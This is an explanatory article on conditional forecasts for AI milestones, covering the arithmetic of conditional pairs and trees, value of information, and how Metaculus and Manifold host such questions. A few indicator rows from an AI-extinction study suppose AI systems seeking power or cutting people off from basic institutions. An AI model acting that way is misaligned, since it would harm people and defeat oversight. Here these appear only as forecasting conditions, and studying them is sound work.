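# Conditional forecasting questions and conditional trees for AI timelines

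## What a conditional forecast says about an AI milestone

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another event does or does not happen. Researchers who forecast advanced artificial intelligence use conditional forecasts because the events they most want to know about are years or decades away, and a forecast about 2030 or 2100 can't be checked for a long time. If a forecaster states in advance how her view of a distant event depends on a nearer one, other people can see what would change her mind and later check whether it did.

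Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, calls the nearer of the two events the parent question and the later one the child question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, calls them the crux and the ultimate question. Plainer terms are *indicator* for the nearer event and *milestone* for the later one. A *conditional pair* is two forecasts of the same milestone, one if the indicator occurs and one if it does not. A *conditional tree* is several indicators in date order, with a probability on each branch and a milestone forecast at the end of each path.

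### A pair about automated coding

Suppose the indicator, c, is that by the end of 2027 some AI system completes, half of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person six months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length in roughly this way and calls the result a 50% time horizon. The milestone, U, is automated coding by the end of 2030. Automated coding can be defined using the "Automated Coder" in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. AI reaches that level when a company building artificial general intelligence would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

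A forecaster gives three numbers:

- P(c) = 0.40, the chance that the indicator occurs
- P(U | c) = 0.70, the chance of the milestone if it does
- P(U | not c) = 0.30, the chance of the milestone if it does not

The numbers are illustrative, and some forecasters in late 2026 would find them much too low. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher, a broader milestone than automated coding, will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

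The pair does not by itself state how likely automated coding is. For that the forecaster has to weight each half by the chance that it applies, which is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c) = 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46

In 40 of 100 imagined futures, AI reaches the six-month task length, and 28 of those 40 go on to automated coding by 2030. In the other 60, AI falls short of that task length, but 18 still reach automated coding by 2030. In total, 46 of the 100 futures have automated coding by 2030.

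The forecaster who now says 46 percent expects to move up by 24 points with probability 0.40, or down by 16 points with probability 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the two movements must balance (0.40 × 24 = 0.60 × 16 = 9.6), so she cannot coherently expect an indicator to raise her forecast if it occurs but leave it unchanged if it doesn't. If an indicator is unlikely, a large rise when it occurs is balanced by a small fall when it doesn't. The two conditional forecasts also imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, meaning that the indicator is about 2.7 times as probable in futures that reach the milestone (28 of 46) as in futures that do not (12 of 54).

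None of this requires task length to cause anything. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees for causal links, and a third factor, such as a surge of investment, could both lengthen the tasks AI can complete and lead to automated coding. The pair of forecasts describes what the forecaster would believe on learning the outcome, not what would follow if somebody forced it.

No one can observe the outcome both with and without the indicator. By January 2028 the indicator will either have occurred or not, and a public platform then annuls (cancels without scoring) the forecast whose condition was not met.

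### Which numbers can go together

Given P(c) and P(U), P(U | c) determines P(U | not c), and vice versa. McCaslin and colleagues used this to shorten their surveys by asking for P(U), P(c) and P(U | c), then calculating P(U | not c). However, people often give three numbers for which the calculated P(U | not c) is below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the forecaster keeps P(c) = 0.40 and P(U | c) = 0.70 but puts automated coding by 2030 at only 0.20. Futures with both the indicator and the milestone then take up 0.28 of the total, more than she has given to the milestone altogether. Solving for the missing half gives P(U | not c) = −0.13, which is nonsense. The rule she has broken is

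P(U | c) × P(c) ≤ P(U)

and psychologists know the mistake as the conjunction fallacy, rating two things together as likelier than one of them alone. It isn't a beginner's error. The superforecasters in the study (generalist forecasters with strong records of accuracy on short-range questions) often made it at first, and the survey software had to ask them to revise.

Dividing both sides of the rule by P(U) and by P(c) gives a limit on how much an indicator can raise the forecast. The *relative risk* of an indicator is P(U | c) / P(U), the factor by which the milestone becomes likelier if the indicator occurs. It cannot exceed 1 / P(c). In the worked example, the relative risk is 0.70 / 0.46, or about 1.5, and the limit is 2.5. An indicator with a 10 percent chance of occurring can multiply the forecast by at most ten, while one with a 90 percent chance can raise it by at most a ninth.

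The limit gives a quick check on real updates. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, raises the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a bit below 30, a relative risk of nearly 2. If the evidence had been a single yes-or-no indicator that the forecaster had anticipated, he could coherently have given that indicator a probability of at most about 50 percent beforehand.

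Forecasts about AI timelines must also satisfy a second limit. The probability that the indicator occurs without the milestone cannot exceed the probability that the milestone does not occur: (1 − P(U | c)) × P(c) ≤ 1 − P(U). Suppose the forecaster puts automated coding by 2030 at 0.90 and keeps her other two numbers. She passes the conjunction test, since 0.28 is below 0.90, but P(U | not c) would have to be 1.03, which is impossible. A survey that checks only the first limit would miss this error. The second limit matters when a forecaster thinks the milestone is nearly certain. McCaslin and colleagues could ignore it because their milestone was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which the superforecasters put at a fraction of one percent.

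McCaslin and colleagues sent inconsistent probabilities back for correction. Molly Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal (2025) are more tolerant of them in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*. In their example, an expert first puts U at 10 percent, then estimates the probability of a related event and the probability of U with and without it. Together, these estimates imply 13 percent for U. Hickman and Agrawal treat the 13 percent as the better-considered figure, and the gap as a sign that the related event was worth thinking about. That seems right as a way to work out what one believes, but it assumes that people judge the parts better than the whole. The parts include conditional probabilities, which McCaslin and colleagues found hard to produce and even to understand.

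### Value of information

A forecaster could name a hundred indicators for automated coding. To choose among them she needs to know how much each would be expected to teach her, and the usual measure comes from information theory. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no forecast p is its *entropy*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the forecaster has no idea which way things will go, and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The *value of information* of an indicator is the entropy of the milestone now, minus the entropy the forecaster expects to be left with once she knows whether the indicator occurred:

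VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U | not c))]

In the example, H(0.46) is 0.995 bits, so the forecaster is almost as uncertain as she could be. She moves to 0.70 if the indicator occurs and to 0.30 if it does not. Those two forecasts happen to have the same entropy, 0.881 bits, so the value of information is 0.995 − 0.881, or about 0.114 bits.

Dividing that by the 0.995 bits of uncertainty she started with gives 11.5 percent, which McCaslin and colleagues call the *percent of maximum*. The maximum is what she would gain from learning the milestone's outcome itself. They adopted the percentage because scores in raw bits are necessarily low for people who are already nearly sure. Someone who puts a milestone at 0.25 percent has only about 0.025 bits of uncertainty to lose, so even a perfect indicator would score lower for them than a mediocre one would for someone at 46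 percent.

An indicator can move a forecast from 46 percent to either 70 or 30 percent, a gap of 40 points between the two outcomes, and still remove only about a ninth of the uncertainty, measured as entropy. This is because 70 and 30 percent are both still very uncertain forecasts, and entropy falls steeply only near 0 and 100 percent.

McCaslin and colleagues also write this quantity as an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence of 0.70 from 0.46 is 0.170 bits, that of 0.30 from 0.46 is 0.077 bits, and weighting them by 0.40 and 0.60 again gives 0.114 bits. In an appendix note, they equate the divergence with the fall in entropy for a positive outcome alone. This is a slip, because the two agree only after averaging over both outcomes. In the example, the divergence on a "yes" is 0.170 bits, while the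 fall in entropy is 0.114 bits.

The program in Hickman and Agrawal's post labels its output as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so it would return 0.034 for this pair, where the answer in bits is 0.114. The change of unit doesn't affect rankings or percentages, but it does make comparisons with figures from elsewhere unreliable. The program also accepts a P(U) that conflicts with the other three inputs, in line with Hickman and Agrawal's tolerance for inconsistency, and the conflict itself then adds to the result. For the expert who moved from 10 to 13 percent, it adds about 0.007 bits that no future event will provide.

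### Why the dramatic indicator usually loses

When people name warning signs, they tend to choose spectacular ones. McCaslin and colleagues saw this in their expert interviews, even though they had asked for events that were at least 10 percent likely. They suspected that the way they asked had encouraged it.

Suppose the spectacular sign is that, by the end of 2027, an AI system designs and writes a complete, widely used operating system with no human help. The forecaster gives this a 5 percent chance, and would put automated coding by 2030 at 95 percent if it happened. Her overall forecast is still 46 percent, so her forecast if the sign doesn't appear, P(U | not c), must be (0.46 − 0.0475) / 0.95, or about 43.4 percent. The value of information is 0.043 bits, which is 4.3 percent of the maximum and well under half the value for the six-month task length.

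If the operating system appears, the forecaster learns a great deal. The divergence is 0.82 bits, nearly five times that of a "yes" on task length. But there is a 95 percent chance that it does not appear, in which case her probability of automated coding by 2030 falls only from 46 to 43.4 percent. The six-month task-length indicator moves that probability by at least 16 points whichever way it resolves. Even if the operating system's appearance made automated coding by 2030 certain, the expected divergence for the operating system question would rise only to 0.058 bits.

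Unlikely indicators can still be useful. One superforecaster in the study by McCaslin and colleagues gave a 0.5 percent chance that by 2030 AI systems would block large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely. If that happened, he would raise his forecast of AI-caused extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. This indicator is one-tenth as likely as the operating system, yet it scored 25 percent of his maximum.

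This is because his milestone, extinction, was even less likely. Multiplying 0.5 percent by 10 percent gives 0.05 percent, which is half of his total probability of extinction, so his forecast would halve if the event didn't happen. For the operating system, the share is only about a tenth (0.0475 out of 0.46), because nearly all the futures with automated coding reach it without the operating system. An improbable indicator can still be informative when the milestone is at least as improbable and mostly depends on it. Forecasts of AI arrival dates seldom meet these conditions, because their milestones tend to have sizeable probabilities and can be reached in many ways. For those forecasts, a likelier but weaker signal is more informative.

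### Adding a second indicator

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer coding uplift to task length for forecasting automated coding. Coding uplift is the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. We can therefore define a second indicator, d, as this speed-up reaching a given factor, such as five, by the end of 2028.

The two indicators go together. If AI manages six-month tasks by the end of 2027, the forecaster puts the fivefold speed-up at 75 percent. If not, she puts it at 25 percent. The tree then has four ends:

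| Six-month tasks by end of 2027 | Fivefold speed-up by end of 2028 | Chance of this branch | Automated coding by end of 2030 | Share of P(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| No | No | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The last column sums to 0.46, as it should. The "yes" branches for task length still average 0.70 and the "no" branches 0.30, so the tree adds detail to the original pair without contradicting it.

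Considered alone, the speed-up has a probability of 0.45. If it occurs, the probability of the milestone rises to 0.33 / 0.45, or 73 percent, a relative risk of 1.59. The relative risk for the task length was 1.52. When both indicators occur, the two relative risks can't both be applied in full, because 0.46 × 1.52 × 1.59 = 1.12, a probability of 112 percent. Multiplying the odds by both likelihood ratios keeps the probability below 100 percent, but it still gives 88 percent where the tree gives 80. If neither indicator occurs, the same method gives 13 percent where the tree gives 20.

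Multiplying the likelihood ratios counts the same evidence twice. Once the forecaster knows that AI can do six-month tasks, she already expects the speed-up, so seeing it should raise her forecast only from 70 to 80 percent, less than the full likelihood ratio would. Multiplying is valid only if the indicators are independent both among futures that reach the milestone and among futures that miss it. They aren't independent here, because the speed-up occurs in 72 percent of futures with automated coding but in 86 percent of those where AI could also do six-month tasks.

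Value of information overlaps in the same way. The task length alone provides 0.114 bits and the speed-up alone provides 0.185, but together they provide 0.211, less than their sum of 0.299. For a forecaster who already has the speed-up figures, the task length adds only 0.026 bits, less than the operating system provided on its own.

Multiplying the relative risks of separate indicators can greatly overstate their combined effect. McCaslin and colleagues took four of the superforecasters' most informative indicators of AI-caused extinction, whose average relative risks, judged separately, were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Their product is about 1,400, which would raise a starting risk of 0.25 percent to about 350 percent, an impossible probability. When the same group judged the indicators in combination, the relative risk for all four was 10.7. Part of the gap comes from the averaging, since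 single respondents with extreme views pushed up the two largest figures and the later survey averaged its answers before dividing them to get the relative risk. But multiplying the four relative risks would be wrong under any method of averaging.

To get that figure, the researchers had to ask about all sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no indicators, and each further indicator doubles the number of combinations. Whether this work is necessary depends on the forecaster. Hickman and Agrawal point out that two questions can seem redundant to one person, who has a single underlying idea that covers both, but separate and essential to another. Someone who thinks of AI progress as one quantity will gain little from a second measure of it.

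### Choosing the threshold and the date

Anyone writing an indicator about task length has to choose a number and a deadline. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of METR's November report, the best systems now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 40 hours in November 2026, the same pace would give about 500 hours, or three months of work, by the end of 2027. An indicator set at one week would therefore be almost worthless as a forecasting question, because its probability is close to 1 and news that everybody already has cannot move the forecast much.

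The table below varies the task length and then the date for the same forecaster and milestone. P(U) stays at 0.46, and the numbers are again illustrative.

| Task length | Deadline | P(c) | P(U given c) | P(U given not c) | Value of information | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | End of 2027 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.048 bits | 4.9 |
| Six months | End of 2027 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.114 bits | 11.5 |
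| Three years | End of 2027 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.054 bits | 5.4 |
| Six months | Mid-2027 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.053 bits | 5.3 |
| Six months | End of 2028 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.130 bits | 13.1 |

Raising the threshold from one month to three years steadily increases the forecast conditional on a "yes", from 50 percent to 90 percent, but the value of information rises and then falls. Success on the one-month indicator would barely change the forecast and only a failure would be informative, which is the reverse of the operating system example. McCaslin and colleagues accounted for this when writing their questions by shifting thresholds or dropping conditions when a question had become too close to certain in either direction.

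Moving the deadline back to the end of 2028 gains a little information, because a failure to reach six-month tasks by then would be a bad sign for reaching the milestone by 2030. It also means waiting another year. If the deadline is late enough, the indicator tends to show only whether the milestone has already happened, so it scores highly but is useless as a warning. Hickman and Agrawal ban indicators whose criteria overlap with the milestone's for a similar reason. "A company dismisses its last human programmer" would score very highly as an indicator of automated coding, but it mostly describes automated coding itself.

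These figures all assume that someone can tell whether the threshold has been crossed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, which was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The title of METR's own November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also refers to the growing difficulty of measurement. A question writer can make the question easier to settle by naming METR's central estimate as the test, but the indicator then includes the noise in that estimate. If the published figure lands on the wrong side of the six-month line 15 percent of the time in either direction, the two conditional forecasts move closer together, from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.62 and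 0.34, and the value of information drops by more than half, from 0.114 bits to 0.054.

The kind of task matters as much as its length. Redwood Research's post predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while its horizon at 90% reliability will be more like hours or days. AI might reach the six-month threshold a year early on such tasks, but that would be much weaker evidence about automated coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) goes further, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can do.

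Even forecasters who rely on the measure are unsure how to connect it to the milestone. Kokotajlo first thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80 percent reliability, then lowered the length to one year in an update a few months later. By August, he, Lifland and Halstead said it was unclear whether any finite task length would be enough.

A forecaster's pair of conditional probabilities should reflect that doubt. Suppose a second forecaster agrees that AI has a 40 percent chance of completing six-month tasks by the end of 2027 and a 46 percent chance of automating coding by 2030, but thinks benchmark tasks are a poor guide to real work. She gives automated coding a probability of 0.55 if the 2027 milestone is reached and 0.40 if it is not. The two forecasters would look identical on a platform that asked only for the unconditional probabilities. But learning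 whether the milestone was reached would give her, on average, 0.016 bits of information about automated coding, a seventh of what it would give the first forecaster, and their forecasts in January 2028 would differ by up to 15 points.

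## Conditional questions on public forecasting platforms

A platform has to ask for both forecasts in the pair to tell those two forecasters apart. Metaculus users first did this by writing separate questions with the same outcome and different conditions. In 2020, for example, they could forecast carbon dioxide levels under a President Trump, Biden or Sanders and compare the answers themselves.

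Ought, a research nonprofit then building a forecasting tool called Elicit, added four pairs of this kind. *Possible Worlds Series*, by Ought staff member amanda@ought, gives two reasons for them. First, every decision rests on an unstated conditional forecast, such as how long employees will spend commuting if a firm moves to a new office. Second, a forecaster who writes down both forecasts in a pair can check whether she believes the difference between them.

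None of the pairs was about AI. Two were conditional on whether Trump won re-election, and asked for the level of the S&P 500 on 1 January 2021 and the number of permanent residents in the United States a year later. Another asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2021 with and without a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The last asked for Uber's earnings with and without Proposition 22, a California ballot measure on the status of app-based drivers.

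The stock market pair shows how much the dates matter. A president elected in November takes office on 20 January, so a figure for 1 January could reflect only investors' reaction to the result, not anything the winner did in office. An AI pair has the same weakness if the milestone's deadline falls too soon after the indicator's.

The site did not link the two questions in each of Ought's pairs. To compare their own answers to a pair, forecasters had to save both in Elicit and import one into the other using its URL. Ought offered to post comparisons of the community's answers in the comments.

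### Linked pairs

Metaculus added conditional pairs to its site in early 2023. Each pair links two yes-or-no questions already on the site, called the parent and the child. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) gives an example in which the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have 5 percent of the search engine market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community put the chance of Alphabet falling below $1 trillion at 56 percent if Bing reached 5 percent and 44 percent if it did not.

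A gap of 12 points provides very little information by the measure from the last section. Whatever chance the forecasters gave Bing, learning the outcome could have removed at most 0.010 bits, or 1 percent, of their uncertainty about Alphabet. The pair on automated coding, which had a gap of 40 points, removed 11.5 percent.

At first, only Metaculus administrators could create conditional pairs. Metaculus soon let anyone submit them for moderators to approve, and at the end of March 2023 it added histograms showing the spread of answers on each branch. Later, the parent or child could be one item from a group of related questions. Metaculus advised writers to look for an interesting relationship between two outcomes, where either one leads to the other or a third factor drives both. This standard is loose and doesn't depend on how likely the parent is.

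Metaculus also ran a tournament, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), to get people used to the format. It lasted from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024, and Metaculus promised a new conditional pair every week. The tournament could rank people only on pairs that resolved before it ended, which excluded nearly every question worth asking about the arrival of advanced AI.

Metaculus's original conditional pairs allowed only a yes-or-no child question. Metaculus later allowed the child to have a numerical or date answer, as Ought's questions had in 2020, though the parent must still be yes-or-no. The example was the date when people reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit, and the date if it doesn't. This is the natural form for an AI timeline because a forecaster can give one distribution of dates for the milestone if the indicator occurs and another if it does not.

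A forecaster can combine her two conditional distributions by averaging their probabilities for each date, weighted by the chance of each condition, but averaging their medians can give the wrong overall median. Suppose she gives an indicator a 40 percent chance of occurring. If it occurs, her median date for the milestone is 2028, and she is 90 percent sure of the milestone by the end of 2031. If it doesn't occur, her median is 2040, with a 25 percent chance by the end of 2031. The weighted average of the medians is about 2035. But her overall probability of the milestone by the end of 2031 is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.51, so her actual median is late 2031.

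### What happens when the parent resolves

Suppose Metaculus hosted a conditional pair on automated coding. The parent question is whether AI can complete six-month software tasks by the end of 2027, and the child question is whether coding will be automated by the end of 2030. A forecaster sees two sliders side by side and sets "if yes" to 70 percent and "if no" to 30 percent. She can change either one while the question is open. To forecast the parent question itself, she has to go to its own page.

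At the start of 2028 an administrator resolves the parent. If AI has fallen short of six-month tasks, Metaculus annuls the "if yes" branch. The 30 percent forecast then waits for the child, which may take until the start of 2031, and Metaculus scores it like any other yes-or-no forecast. The possible results are:

| Six-month tasks by end of 2027 | Automated coding by end of 2030 | 70 percent forecast ("if yes") | 30 percent forecast ("if no") |
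|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Scored against a yes | Annulled |
| Yes | No | Scored against a no | Annulled |
| No | Yes | Annulled | Scored against a yes |
| No | No | Annulled | Scored against a no |

The two branches can end at different times. If AI reaches six-month tasks in March 2027, the parent can resolve at once and the "if no" branch closes. If AI never does, the "if yes" branch stays open until the deadline, because nobody can rule the event out before then. A forecaster who thinks an indicator is very unlikely can therefore wait years for Metaculus to cancel her "if yes" forecast.

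Metaculus introduced annulment as a separate resolution in April 2023. Before that, it resolved every question it couldn't settle as "ambiguous." It now uses "ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts, for instance because a data source has disappeared, and annuls questions whose assumptions have failed. Both resolutions could affect a conditional pair about AI. If METR stopped publishing time horizons in 2027, the parent question might resolve as ambiguous, and nobody could then establish that either branch's condition had been met.

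A badly worded parent question is worse, because it can lead the platform to keep the wrong branch. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Metaculus question about war between great powers, defined as the ten countries with the largest military budgets. After the Russian invasion, Ukraine's military spending rose to eighth in the world in 2023. Russia was also in the top ten, so the question resolved as though a great power war had begun. If a conditional pair had used a yes-or-no version of that question as its parent, Metaculus would have annulled the branch for a world without such a war. It would then have scored forecasts meant for a much more violent world against events in the actual one.

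Nor does the site make the numbers agree with one another. The parent, the child and the pair each have their own forecasters, and the figure that Metaculus displays for each is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Even if the same people answered everything, and each of them was perfectly coherent, the medians could still conflict:

| Forecaster | Indicator | Milestone if yes | Milestone if no | Milestone overall |
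|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.545 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first three rows obey the law of total probability. The last row does not, because 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10 is 0.35, well short of the 0.50 displayed for the milestone. So a mismatch between a pair and its child question doesn't prove that anybody reasoned badly, but it does mean that nobody should use the four displayed numbers in the formula for value of information as if they came from one forecaster.

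### Refunds on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet a play currency called mana. A market there can produce a conditional probability if it refunds the bets when the condition fails. Take a market on automated coding by 2030 that counts only if AI manages six-month tasks by the end of 2027. A "yes" share costs some price p, as a fraction of one mana. It pays one mana if both events happen, and nothing if the tasks arrive but automated coding does not. If the tasks never arrive, Manifold cancels the market and the trader gets p back. Her expected profit on each share is

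P(c) × (P(U | c) − p)

which is zero when the price equals the conditional probability. Traders who disagree with the price therefore have a reason to move it towards P(U | c). Whether the resulting price reveals anything about causes is a separate problem.

That reason is weaker when the condition is unlikely, because the formula multiplies the trader's expected gain by P(c). Suppose the price is 0.60, she thinks it should be 0.70, and the condition has a 40 percent chance of holding. She expects to gain 0.04 on a stake of 0.60, or about 7 percent, and may have to wait until the end of 2030 for it. Now suppose the condition is the complete operating system from the last section, with a 5 percent chance. If the price is 0.85 and she thinks it should be 0.95, the gap is still ten points, but she expects to gain only 0.6 percent of her stake. Hardly anyone would bother to correct that price.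 Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so they lose only their time when a branch lapses.

Manifold cancels a market by resolving it to N/A. Traders get their mana back, and Manifold reclaims any profit they made by selling shares. Someone who buys at 40 and sells at 60 loses the gain of 20 when the condition fails, perhaps years later, and her balance can go below zero if she has already spent the mana.

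With real money, traders could cash out such profits before a cancellation reversed them. When Manifold announced a move towards real-money gambling in 2024, *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* reported that the site would have to ban N/A resolutions as part of tighter rules. Under the rules in force in April 2026, mana could not be converted to cash, but the restriction remained. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market, and Manifold warns users not to create one that relies on their doing so. Creators therefore can't guarantee the refund that a conditional market needs to work.

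Manifold users can avoid cancellation by creating a multiple-choice market with an answer for each combination of the two events. For the pair on automated coding the four prices would be:

- six-month tasks and automated coding, 28 percent
- six-month tasks without automated coding, 12 percent
- automated coding without six-month tasks, 18 percent
- neither, 42 percent

The conditional probability is 28 / (28 + 12), or 70 percent. The market can always pay out on one of the four outcomes, and it also gives the probability of the indicator, which a refunded market does not.

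This works badly for unlikely indicators. In the operating system example, the first two prices should be 4.75 and 0.25 percent, giving a conditional probability of 95 percent. If the second price is one percentage point too high, the calculation gives 4.75 / 6, or 79 percent. Few traders would tie up mana for years to correct a one-point error.

### Pairs about AI

None of the conditional pairs with which Metaculus introduced the format has an AI milestone as its child question. No one seems to have published the forecasts for both branches of any pair on when AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive, or a count of how many AI pairs have resolved. Anyone can still write a conditional pair. Metaculus was giving instructions for submitting them in October 2025, after a complete rewrite of the site that cut or simplified some of its less popular features.

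The best-documented conditional pairs about AI concern extinction. In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) posted a series of ten questions on Metaculus, based on the most informative indicators from its interviews with experts. McCaslin and colleagues had asked whether AI will reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100. The series repeats that question, asks about four nearer-term indicators, and links each indicator to the extinction question in a conditional pair. FRI said it wanted to compare the community's forecasts with those in the study. The series ends on 1 July 2100.

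A related market on Manifold does show values for both sides. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human...* takes four indicators from the same study and has two answers for each. A copy from May 2026 gives these probabilities of extinction:

| Indicator | If it occurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes away people's access to basic institutions on a large scale ("administrative disempowerment") before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
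| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| An AI catastrophe before 2050 meets an insufficient response | 66% | 4% |

Apparently only two people had traded, and the prices don't fit together. The unconditional probability of extinction is the same in every row and must lie between the two conditional figures. It is therefore at most 13 percent according to the revenue row and at least 13 percent according to the shutdown row, so it must be exactly 13 percent. That would make revenue growth at that pace certain and a shutdown for power-seeking impossible. Even allowing for rounding, revenue growth would need a probability of at least 87 percent and a shutdown at most 3 percent, and whoever set these prices probably believed neither.

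The two answers in the catastrophe row aren't a proper pair, because both assume a catastrophe before 2050. They leave out futures with no catastrophe, where most people would expect extinction to be least likely. The row's 62-point gap compares a catastrophe handled badly with one handled adequately, so it is little help to a forecaster considering what follows if no catastrophe occurs.

Even the 13 percent is far above the fraction of one percent that superforecasters gave in FRI's own study. But there were only two traders, so the difference is almost no evidence of what Manifold forecasters in general believe.

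More traders would have had little reason to join. At least four of the eight answers will have a condition that fails, and a moderator will have to cancel them. A winning bet on extinction can't pay anyone. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* uses a question about AI killing everyone as its example of a market that can never resolve, and says that moderators may exclude such markets from its leagues and withdraw their subsidies. Manifold lends traders mana against their open bets, which makes long waits easier to bear, but only on markets that count towards the leagues and have more than ten traders.

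The Metaculus pairs avoid the problem of payment, but they still can't be scored if extinction happens, because no one will be left to score them. Forecasters can therefore only ever see a "no" result, which would come in 2100. Before then, Metaculus will only annul one branch of each pair. The pairs may still be a useful record of what people thought each indicator would mean, but they can't help anyone decide whom to trust about AI in this century.

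### Questions that assume AGI

Some Metaculus questions are about what happens after AGI arrives. One series looks five years past that point and includes a question on whether there will be universal basic income by then. In one reading, that question had 94 forecasters and a probability of 35 percent, after a change of 10 percent within a week. At the time, about 1,700 people had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system would be announced, and their estimate was 11 April 2028. In Metaculus's list of AGI questions of 26 July 2026, that estimate had moved to 23 August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters.

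The basic income question had about one-eighteenth as many forecasters as the date question, perhaps partly because the answer is years away. Based on the July estimate, the answer is due in August 2033 if the five years start with weakly general AI, or in October 2037 if they start with the more demanding "first general AI system", which was estimated for October 2032 in the same list.

These questions have only one branch. Forecasters aren't asked how likely universal basic income would be in the same year without AGI, so the 35 percent can't show how much difference they expect AGI to make. The question also can't help forecast when AGI will arrive, because it assumes that AGI exists.

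Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. This is closer to a timeline question, because adding the gap to the date of weak AGI gives a date for superintelligence. But adding the two medians gives only a rough answer, because different people may forecast each question and the gap may depend on when weak AGI arrives. The gap will probably be short if AGI comes early because AI is already speeding up research, but it might be long if a chip shortage delays AGI. A conditional question with a date as its child could capture this dependence, for example by asking for the date of superintelligence if weak AGI arrives before 2029 and if it does not.

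### Key factors

Metaculus also lists "key factors" under some questions. On the question about weakly general AI, an upward arrow marks AI agents reliably completing chains of more than fifty steps, with published evaluations. A downward arrow marks delays in power-grid connections and permits, together with export controls on advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory. A third factor, a Chinese war over Taiwan before weakly general AI arrives, has no arrow.

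The arrows seem to indicate more or less progress towards AGI, not a later or earlier date. The arrow for reliable agents points up, for example, although they would presumably bring the date forward. The list shows what other people think matters, and usually in which direction, but not how likely each event is or how many months it would move the forecast.

Turning the factor about delays into a conditional pair would require splitting it, because grid connections and export controls can change independently. A usable parent question might be whether the United States will tighten its controls on high-bandwidth memory before the end of 2027. Forecasters would then give a spread of AGI dates for each answer. The two spreads might well be nearly the same, either because forecasters already expected the controls or because they thought companies would find a way around them, and an arrow would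 look the same in both cases.

Metaculus has considered how to turn lists of arguments into questions like that. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, Metaculus employee Sylvain Chevalier proposed collecting forecasters' arguments and base rates in a structured form, so that newcomers would not have to read thirty long comments. Language models could extract some of this from the discussion, and forecasters would correct it. Key factors look like a simple version of this idea.

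Chevalier also described conditional pairs as a first step towards trees, in which a user could set one event to true or false and see how the probabilities change throughout the tree. Separately, he suggested supporting decision-makers with tournaments in which forecasters and experts compete to find high-impact interventions and short-term proxies for their effects. The winning entries would be plausible ones that produced widely different forecasts of an important outcome, which is close to selecting for the highest value of information. Entries could be judged straight away, without waiting for the outcome, because the prize would depend on the difference between the forecasts in the two branches.

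## The conditional trees study of AI experts, 2022 to 2024

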